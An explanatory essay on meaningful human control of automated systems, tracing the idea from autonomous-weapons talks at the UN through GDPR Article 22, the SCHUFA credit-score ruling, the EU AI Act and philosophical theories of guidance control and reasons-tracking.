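# Meaningful human control and its limits: when a person is still the decider or the author

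## Where the idea of meaningful human control came from and how it spread

People have meaningful human control over a machine when they control its actions well enough to count as in charge of them, rather than merely being present while it acts. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 to demand such control over weapons that pick their own targets. Engineers, doctors and philosophers have since applied it to surgical robots, diagnostic software, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence in general. Copyright lawyers ask a closely related question about "creative control" when someone makes a picture with an image generator. People in these debates disagree mainly about what makes human control good enough, since hardly anyone opposes it.

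### A phrase for killer robots

By the spring of 2013 the British government was promising that people would always control its weapons. Richard Moyes and his colleagues at Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons do to civilians, thought the promise meant little until ministers defined control. That April Article 36 asked for a stricter standard, meaningful human control over individual attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, began its public work the same month, and the phrase soon spread among diplomats.

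Three years later, Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff set out the reasoning in a briefing for delegates to the United Nations weapons talks. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control.

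The demand for meaningful human control depends mainly on the premise that pressing a button is not enough. Without that premise, an army could meet the demand by seating a conscript next to the machine to press the button. The premise is probably also why the idea spread so widely, since many people outside armies spend their days pressing some equivalent of that button.

Roff and Moyes acknowledge that neither premise settles how much understanding is enough. They use "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needs a shared definition, and they often drop the word. They leave open what people should control (the weapon itself, or the wider situation in which someone uses it), how far removed a person may be in time or distance, and whether engineers can program part of the control into the machine. Current practice is hard to use as a guide, because soldiers already have only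 limited control over some of their weapons. Roff and Moyes expect some of the answers to be political.

What they do offer is a list of things that increase human control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out what goals it pursues and why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the system works and the setting in which it will work.
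- A person starts the process while that information is still current, and there is a way to interrupt it in time.
- Identifiable people face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

The setting matters because a weapon's predictability depends partly on where it is used. A munition that homes in on the heat of large engines may be predictable in an empty desert but unpredictable beside a motorway. In the item about interruption, Roff and Moyes allow that the timely intervention may come from another system or process instead of a person, and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. So even the people who introduced the phrase did not ask for a person to control the machine at every moment. They spread control across design, purchase and training before a war, decisions during attacks, and accountability afterwards.

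### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

The United States had its own formula before Article 36 did. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates defended this wording at the UN talks, and their reasons were better than critics sometimes acknowledge.

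Part of the appeal is that "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, so the right amount of human involvement can differ between a missile-defence battery, which has seconds to react, and a strike that officers plan over several days. The choice of "judgement" over "control" matters too. In a working paper for the 2018 talks, the American delegation pointed out that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. A commander might also weigh an attack carefully and then leave the aiming to a machine that aims better than any person. On this view, the important thing is that the weapon does what the commander intended.

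The reflexive operator is the same as Roff and Moyes's button-presser, so the two camps agree on that point. They disagree about who sets the standard. With "appropriate", the state that fields the weapon decides how much judgement each situation calls for, and outsiders have little to hold it to. Those who wanted "meaningful" wanted a minimum standard, though they had not yet worked out what it should be.

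### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states put autonomous weapons on their agenda in late 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Decisions need consensus, so any one state can block a text, which largely explains what happened to the wording.

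In 2023 the member states asked the group for the "elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a draft that he revised between rounds. The key clause left out the word "meaningful". An early version, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, contained a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By September 2025 the phrase had become "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates were arguing over what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The wording seems to combine the campaigners' "control" with the Americans' "judgment" and "appropriate".

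At that session, Pakistan's delegation tried to distinguish judgement from control. It proposed that a person exercises judgement in asking whether a target is lawful, whether the likely civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Control, under this proposal, is the power to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. A person can have either without the other, and the distinction is useful well beyond weapons.

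At its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group removed many of the safeguards in the June draft, as the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) found when it compared the draft with the final report in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The final report dropped the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what these weapons do. It also dropped the ban on using them where the attacker cannot foresee and limit the effects as the laws of war require. It no longer barred substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission settings in mid-operation without a person's approval, and it no longer limited the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself.

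Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, and a representative of the University of Nottingham answered the next day with definitions from robotics. Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn; Pakistan replied that it wanted predictable weapons and had never asked for absolutely predictable ones. On the clause about foreseeable effects, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require knowing a weapon's effects in advance in order to use it. The United States thought the clause duplicated another. Austria was baffled by the objections, since the clause had long stood in the draft without complaint and, in its view, only restated existing law. Whoever was right about the law, the original idea clearly lost something,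 since predictable, reliable and transparent technology was the first item on Roff and Moyes's list.

Delegates also fought over the order of "judgement" and "control". The June draft had "human judgement and control", and a working paper of August 2026 from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed to the measures attached to that clause as practical guidance. The phrase had become "control and human judgment" by the time in den Bosch presented the final report, a week after its adoption, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that order, "human" no longer modifies "control", so a state can read control as something a machine does without people. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who had resisted the change. At the same meeting, Russia called human control an important element in complying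 with the law and added that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report then went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The 128 member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument. The conference president told reporters that some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, had ruled out a mandate for a treaty, although campaigners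 counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a demand that had still not become a rule after thirteen years.

### Beyond weapons

The phrase met less resistance outside the arms talks. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed its best-known theory, which requires a system to respond to human reasons, and they intended it for cars as well as weapons. Others applied the idea to surgical robots, where a surgeon who supervises automated stitching has to be able to step in before a bad stitch does harm. In diagnosis, the worry is whether the radiologist who signs a report has examined the X-ray or only the software's mark on it.

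With so many users, the phrase began to cover different things. The philosopher Scott Robbins sorted them by asking which word "meaningful" belongs to.

The word "meaningful" may apply to "human". In that case, the person in control must have the capacities, and perhaps the qualifications, that the job needs. A child alone in a self-driving car would not qualify, and neither would a clever adult with no medical training who is in charge of software that reads X-rays. Uber seems to have had a similar idea when it gave its test drivers three weeks of training before letting them supervise its self-driving cars.

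More often people attach "meaningful" to "control", and ask whether the person's control is more than nominal. Robbins gives two reasons it may not be. The first is psychological. Drivers need on average 8 to 15 seconds after an alarm to grasp what is happening around them, and in a dangerous situation one second can decide the outcome. The second is that the person may lack knowledge. When an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security threat and he lost his permission to travel to the United States, the official who dealt with him did not know why it had flagged him, and more time would not have helped.

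The last reading takes "the meaningful" as a noun, so that people should keep control over the things that matter in life, including what counts as good, beautiful or worth doing. Robbins's example is a film studio that bought software to inform its decisions on casting and which films to make. Even if someone competent supervises the system with perfect attention, the standard for a good film will have come to depend on patterns that nobody can interpret. Unlike the other two readings, which concern how well a person supervises a machine, this one concerns which decisions people should hand over at all, so better supervision would not resolve the complaint.

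### In, on and off the loop, and who is responsible

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when they take part in each decision, like a drone operator who must release every missile. A person is on the loop when they watch and can override, like a sailor supervising a naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. A person is off the loop when they cannot intervene once the system has started. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

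The experts' report of September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that the test is what the system can do, which makes the category wide. A sentry gun that can fire by itself would seem to belong to it even when a soldier approves each shot. Being "in the loop" describes only a person's place in the process, so Roff and Moyes's button-presser can be in the loop without controlling anything.

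Much of the worry about people off the loop, or idle within it, concerns blame. A responsibility gap occurs when it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for a harm, because no one had enough knowledge or control. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a much-discussed example in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee what it would learn, the commander did not order the attack, and punishing an aircraft makes no sense. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist.

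Responsibility comes in several kinds. A person is accountable for something when others may fairly blame or praise them for it, as they may blame a surgeon who operates drunk and injures a patient. A person is answerable for something when they must give the reasons for it, as a minister must explain to parliament why a junior official refused a visa. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's values, as when a clerk on a modest salary gives half of it away and tells nobody. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. For example, the minister must explain the visa refusal even if they think it was heartless.

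### Two cases

Two invented cases give the rival views something definite to disagree about.

In the first, a bank loan officer receives 200 machine recommendations to sign in an eight-hour day, each to grant or refuse an application. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each one, without breaks. The officer overrides two of the 200.

The officer is in the loop 200 times, but it is harder to tell whether the officer decides each outcome or only passes on the machine's output. The bank's records, with an override rate of 1 per cent, would be the same whether the officer read every file and found the machine nearly always right or read nothing and overrode the machine twice because a name looked familiar.

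What the officer can know also matters. Robbins contrasts a program that applies lending rules people wrote with one that has derived its own rules from past loans. An officer using the written rules can point a disappointed applicant to the relevant rule, but one using the learned rules may have only a score, even though someone at the bank has to answer when the applicant asks why.

In the second case, an illustrator writes 30 prompts for an image generator, receives 120 images, and picks one without changing it. Nobody is harmed, so the issue is credit more than blame, and the question is whether the illustrator is the image's author. The answer may differ between law and philosophy.

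The officer at the bank accepts 99 per cent of what the machine puts forward, while the illustrator rejects more than 99 per cent. Rejecting more does not by itself give the illustrator more control. An application has only two possible outcomes, and the officer can choose either by signing. The illustrator chose one picture by turning down 119 others, but did not draw any of it.

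## The view that a person must decide each case

The strictest view of meaningful human control holds that a person must consider and decide every case in which a machine could seriously harm someone. On this view, a general who approves a campaign has not yet decided whom to kill, and a bank director who approves a lending model has not yet decided whether a particular applicant gets a loan. Campaigners have argued for this view most fully in the case of weapons. European data protection law has included a milder version for civilian decisions since a 1995 directive.

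### Control over individual attacks

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) states that "humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations." Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote the memorandum with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic for delegates to the UN talks.

The main reason for having a person decide each attack is that the laws of war require a judgment about each attack. An attacker has to distinguish combatants from civilians, and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and has to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. These judgments depend on the place and moment. If a commander approves a strike on a column of trucks on Monday and a bus has joined the column by Tuesday, the earlier approval is of little use.

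The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) gives an example of how much interpretation this can take in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, the act must be likely to harm a military operation or protected people, must cause that harm in a single step, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers to stop an unlawful attack on their family does not meet the last condition and so remains a protected civilian, but a sensor would register a person firing a rifle at troops.

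Arms law already has rules that depend on who triggers a weapon. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. It therefore allows a soldier to detonate a Claymore mine but prohibits rigging the same mine to a tripwire. States banned victim-triggered mines largely because the mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. An autonomous weapon might be able to, so the precedent is weaker than it looks.

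Human Rights Watch also cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua to show that lawyers can work with the concept of control. By Nicaragua's account, that support included money, training, weapons and the selection of targets. The court held that the United States was still not responsible for the rebels' crimes, because responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. The case also shows that when control is only general, those who gave extensive support can deny that they controlled a particular act.

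Asaro does not think that putting a person in the loop is enough. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can start using lethal force "without the specific, conscious, and deliberate decision of a human operator". To make such a decision, the operator needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and has to be accountable for the result. Otherwise, the operator is in the same position as the button-presser Roff and Moyes describe. Asaro adds that it is irresponsible to design a system that makes people decide without meeting these requirements.

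Critics charge that this demand is a disguised ban, but Human Rights Watch itself openly called a requirement for meaningful human control the "equivalent" of a ban in 2018. It called again for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the November review conference.

### Why a more accurate machine would not settle the matter

Some objections to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if the machines became good enough. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the Red Cross in separating these technical objections from objections of principle, which hold whatever a machine can do. Some of the technical objections have weakened. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives, but lawyers now use language models for something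 very similar. The view that a person must decide each case therefore has to rest mainly on the objections of principle.

One of Asaro's arguments is that due process entitles people who stand to lose their lives or their rights to ask whether officials applied a rule correctly and whether the rule suits their circumstances at all, and to ask this of someone who can understand the question. Asaro thinks that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice, so no level of accuracy would qualify a machine to replace it.

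Asaro also argues from how armies delegate authority. A commander may delegate a decision to a subordinate, who becomes responsible for it, but the commander must still oversee the subordinate. A machine cannot be responsible for anything, so in his view a commander cannot delegate this authority to one.

One objection is that if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, more people will die if a person has to decide. Asaro answers that such a machine could advise a person, who would still make the final decision. This seems right when there is time to consider the advice. It does not help a ship's crew with only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and some of the benefit is lost if people often overrule good advice.

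The argument from dignity is about what an attacker owes the people under attack. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of losing it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Symons's *Banning killer robots*, argued that a weapon's algorithms would turn lives into numbers and so reduce people to objects, soldiers as much as civilians. Robert Sparrow thinks that even in war people must acknowledge each other as persons. He argues that when a machine launches the attack, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

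The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees. She argues that a robot following its algorithms is not being disrespectful, just as a lion is not being inconsiderate when it hunts. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Tamburrini reply that Burri reduces the decision to kill to a check that the target is legitimate, even though a soldier who may lawfully shoot someone can still choose to spare them.

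Burri's comparison is also weak because people build robots and send them to war, which they do not do with lions. But if people send the robot, then somebody did decide to kill, only in less detail than a sniper does. An artillery crew that shells a grid square does not consider its victims individually either, and few people think artillery is in itself an affront to dignity. The dignity argument is most persuasive where a machine picks out individual people, and has almost no force where it shoots at incoming shells. It also counts against a soldier who approves targets without looking at them, because that soldier does not acknowledge the people targeted either.

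### Three roles for the person

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what the person is there to do, and find three roles that any meaningful control has to preserve.

The person's first role is to be a "fail-safe actor" who catches the machine's failures before they kill civilians. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that hardly any soldier would make. A weapon that does better than soldiers on average could still fail disastrously in a case that a person would find easy.

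This is a good reason to have a reviewer only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a machine gets 4 of 200 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 2 of those but wrongly overturns 4 of the other 196 leaves 6 mistakes instead of 4.

The person is also an "accountability attractor", someone a court can fairly convict if the attack is a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a weapon that picks its own target can create a responsibility gap like the one in Sparrow's example. Some lawyers would make the state that used the weapon pay for all the damage, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation cannot replace a criminal conviction, because it repairs a loss but does not declare that someone did wrong. The role is fair only if the person could have prevented the crime, since otherwise the army has just arranged for someone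 to take the blame.

Finally, the person serves as a "moral agency enactor", meaning that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property should be made by someone capable of moral choice. This restates the argument from dignity as a duty.

How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how predictable it is. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and propose a strict default, with exceptions that states would have to agree on.

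| Level | What the program and the person do | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | As an agreed exception, for targets that people chose at the planning stage or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
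| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | As an agreed exception, for defence against objects such as shells and missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits of time and space are so tight that the targeting decision is still clearly a person's |

This version of the view does not require a person to decide every shot. It allows Israel's Iron Dome to intercept rockets under supervision. But it treats even human approval of a target chosen by a machine as an exception, though many people would call that human control. The loan officer with 200 recommendations is at level 3, and the illustrator who picks one image out of 120 is at level 2.

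The default matters because it determines who may relax the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend different levels of control for different uses of autonomous weapons, and under their proposal no state could exempt itself. American policy similarly sets different levels for different uses, but it lets senior officials waive them.

Armed forces have sometimes insisted on case-by-case control without a treaty requiring it. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only find its own targets, searching inside an area the operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

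### Article 22 and the credit score

Asaro suggested that similar arguments might apply to evictions, foreclosures and refusals of healthcare. European law had already moved partly in that direction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

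A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, and can give their side and contest the result. Article 22 is therefore milder than what Human Rights Watch wants for weapons, since it often allows an automated decision first and brings in a human only when someone complains. The difference is reasonable because a bank can reverse a refusal.

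Much of Article 22's reach depends on the word "solely". If any human signature were enough to take a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the rule by hiring someone to sign. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to delete some entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, lost, and went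 to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan in almost all cases.

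They also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not be the decider. The bank could not explain the score, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. OQ would have no one to give the reasons for the decision. This gap in answerability is much like the gap in blame that worries critics of autonomous weapons.

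Under the judgment, the decision lies with whatever determined the outcome, and who signed matters little. This test is useful well beyond credit, but the judgment did not settle the result for OQ, because the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the court had to establish whether the score had in fact played a determining role, which depends on how lenders behave, and whether German law provided a valid exception. The judgment also left open how much a person at the bank would have to do for the decision to become theirs.

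### Britain's test and the AI Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

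British law adopted the word "meaningful" twelve years after the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in the debate on weapons, but the statute that did so also loosened the rules on automated decisions. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Organisations may automate other significant decisions as long as they tell people, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request.

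Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the maker of a "high-risk" system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

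Most of this lets people step in but leaves open how often they do. The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in each case for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among these systems. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028, according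 to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body.

### How to tell a review from a signature

Regulators recognised early that companies might add a person for show. The EU's data protection authorities warned in guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not persuade the judges that the review was much more than symbolic.

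Taken together, the guidelines, the AI Act and Asaro's conditions for operators suggest four marks of a real review:

- The reviewer has the authority to change the result, and the organisation acts on the change.
- The reviewer is competent, in the subject as well as in the use of the software. A lending decision needs someone who understands lending.
- The reviewer has the relevant information about the case, not just the score, and some idea of how the system produced the score.
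- The reviewer has enough time to make use of all this.

Of these marks, legal texts cover time the least. Neither the guidelines nor Article 14 sets a minimum review time, perhaps because no single figure would suit both a parking fine and a mortgage.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, worked out a similar list, with four conditions, from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and asked what a person needs to do that.

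Overseers need causal power, the ability to change the outcome. This corresponds to the legal mark of authority, and it rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Overseers also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what to do about it. Information, competence and time all contribute to this. Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps overseers meet these conditions, not as a separate condition.

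Their other two conditions have no clear place on the legal list. One is self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it out. People may lack it when they are exhausted or when their work is so dull that almost anyone's mind would wander. The other is fitting intentions, which means that overseers want to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software may have all the power and information the job requires and use them to reject good candidates.

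According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If that is right, the legal marks both improve decisions and help make it fair to blame the overseer, because it would be unfair to blame one who lacked power or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini's accountability and fail-safe roles would then need much the same working conditions.

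Sterz and colleagues differ from Asaro on a more basic point. They would have to call oversight ineffective if the overseer did not reduce risk, however carefully that person deliberated. Asaro would still want a person to decide, because he sees deliberation as part of what the state owes the people it might harm.

### The loan officer

The bank officer appears to have authority, since the two overrides took effect. The officer has worked in lending for years and is presumably competent. Whether the officer has enough information depends on whether the software applies written rules or rules it learned from past loans.

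Time is the hardest mark to meet. An experienced officer with 2.4 minutes for each of the 200 files might confirm an obvious case, but could not read a complicated file and also consider whether the machine had misread it. If a proper review takes ten minutes on average, one officer can do 48 a day, and the bank needs slightly more than four officers for work it now gives to one. The officer's self-control is also doubtful by the 150th file, and the officer's intentions may depend on whether the bank rewards speed.

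Suppose the machine recommended 40 refusals and the officer approved two of those loans. The other 38, or 95 per cent, were refused as recommended, which is close to the "almost all cases" that counted against SCHUFA's scores. A careful officer could have the same record, so the British data protection regulator looks for further evidence. Under its guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

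On these facts, the bank would probably struggle to show that the officer decides. In the EU, it would then need an exception under Article 22, most likely consent or contractual necessity, and would have to offer refused applicants a human review. The reviewer would also have to do more than sign off on the result, so giving the same officer another 2.4 minutes would hardly help.

### Powers are easier to require than judgement

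An inspector could check most of the marks at the bank in an afternoon. The officer has a login that permits overrides, a training certificate, a screen that shows the whole file, and a workload from which the inspector can calculate the time available for each application. The bank has an officer so that a person thinks about the applications, but it is much harder to establish whether the officer does so.

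Sterz and colleagues encounter this difficulty when they compare their conditions with the AI Act. They find provisions that match causal power, epistemic access and, to some extent, self-control, but little that matches fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they intend. Article 14 requires a company to build a system that a person can overrule, but it cannot make the person consider overruling it. Critics such as Ben Green go further and argue that people are often unable to provide the oversight such rules require. Experiments on reviewers bear on whether they are right.

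More specific rules do not obviously help. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, campaigners from Article 36 told delegates in 2025 that "meaningful human control" was a shorthand that states had to give substance through more specific obligations. They were surely right that the phrase needs spelling out. But specific obligations tend to concern things that an inspector can check, such as time limits, training and the power to abort, and a person can meet all of these obligations without exercising any judgement.

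Regulators could try to encourage judgement indirectly by requiring written reasons. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, even when they should. Requiring reasons for approvals as well would remove that incentive, though a tired officer can paste the same sentence into 198 files. Regulators could also have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's, so that its answer does not influence theirs. This is probably the best of these options, but the bank would lose much of the time it bought the software to save.

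A bank could also slip a few files with known errors into the queue and count how many the officer catches. This would measure attention more directly than an override rate does. But it would miss part of what Asaro wants from a human decision, since an officer can catch every planted error without ever asking whether the bank's rule is fair to the particular applicant.

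## The view that the system must follow human reasons

In the best-known theory of meaningful human control, people are in control if the whole system of people and machines would behave differently when there was good reason to, and if somebody understands the system well enough to be responsible for it. Nobody has to decide each case, so a bank might meet that standard with a loan officer who never overrides the software, or with no loan officer at all.

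Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took much of their theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* from work on free will, in which philosophers had long asked what sort of control makes someone responsible for an everyday act.

### Guidance control

Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for an act only if their decision was free from the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if such causes explain everything they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in this dispute, but compatibilism suits their purpose because it focuses on the process that leads to an act, and that process can include a machine. If responsibility instead came from a special power that only human minds have, it might disappear whenever someone handed part of a decision to a machine.

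They borrow the theory of "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to an act its mechanism. A person has guidance control over an act if its mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive and is the person's own.

A mechanism is reasons-responsive if it would lead the person to act differently given a strong enough reason. An agoraphobic who sees someone collapse in the street may accept that they ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. Their fear would keep them indoors in almost any circumstances, so it would be unfair to blame them. A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism has to recognise reasons in many situations but needs to act on them in only some. If it had to act on every reason it recognised, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it.

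These other situations are imaginary, and the person need not be able to bring them about. We use them to describe the actual mechanism, much as we call a glass fragile because of what would happen if someone dropped it.

The mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Someone who has undergone brainwashing may respond quite sensibly to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. (Whether a machine's advice can influence a reviewer in anything like this way is a matter for experiments.)

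### Nozick's conditionals and the tracking condition

To apply this to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They use Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge to explain what it means for such a mixed mechanism to respond to reasons.

Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee just before the last point. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final between the same two players, which Federer also won. You come back, see him win, and switch off. The rain clears and Federer wins the real match too. Your belief that he is champion is true, and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it. Nozick's explanation is that a person knows something only if four things hold:

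1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true in somewhat different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

Your belief about Federer fails the third test, because you would have held it even if he had lost. Nozick says that a belief that passes all four tests "tracks" the truth, as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

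A weapon's sensors can pass or fail in the same way. A commander might rely on them to find out whether there are children at a target. The sensors track the presence of children if they would report children when any were there, and only then. They need not be infallible, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond both to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. For example, if the people at the target turn out to be fighters carrying explosives, the commander may have a new reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

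### A wolf in the snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would therefore have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

The program passes the test most software buyers would apply, which is whether it gets the answers right. It fails Nozick's third test, because it would have labelled the animal a wolf even if it had not been one. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless it includes cases in which the misleading clue and the real one point to different answers. A credit score based on applicants' postcodes could be accurate for years and still wrongly rate a careful borrower in a poor district as a bad risk,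 just as the program labels the husky a wolf.

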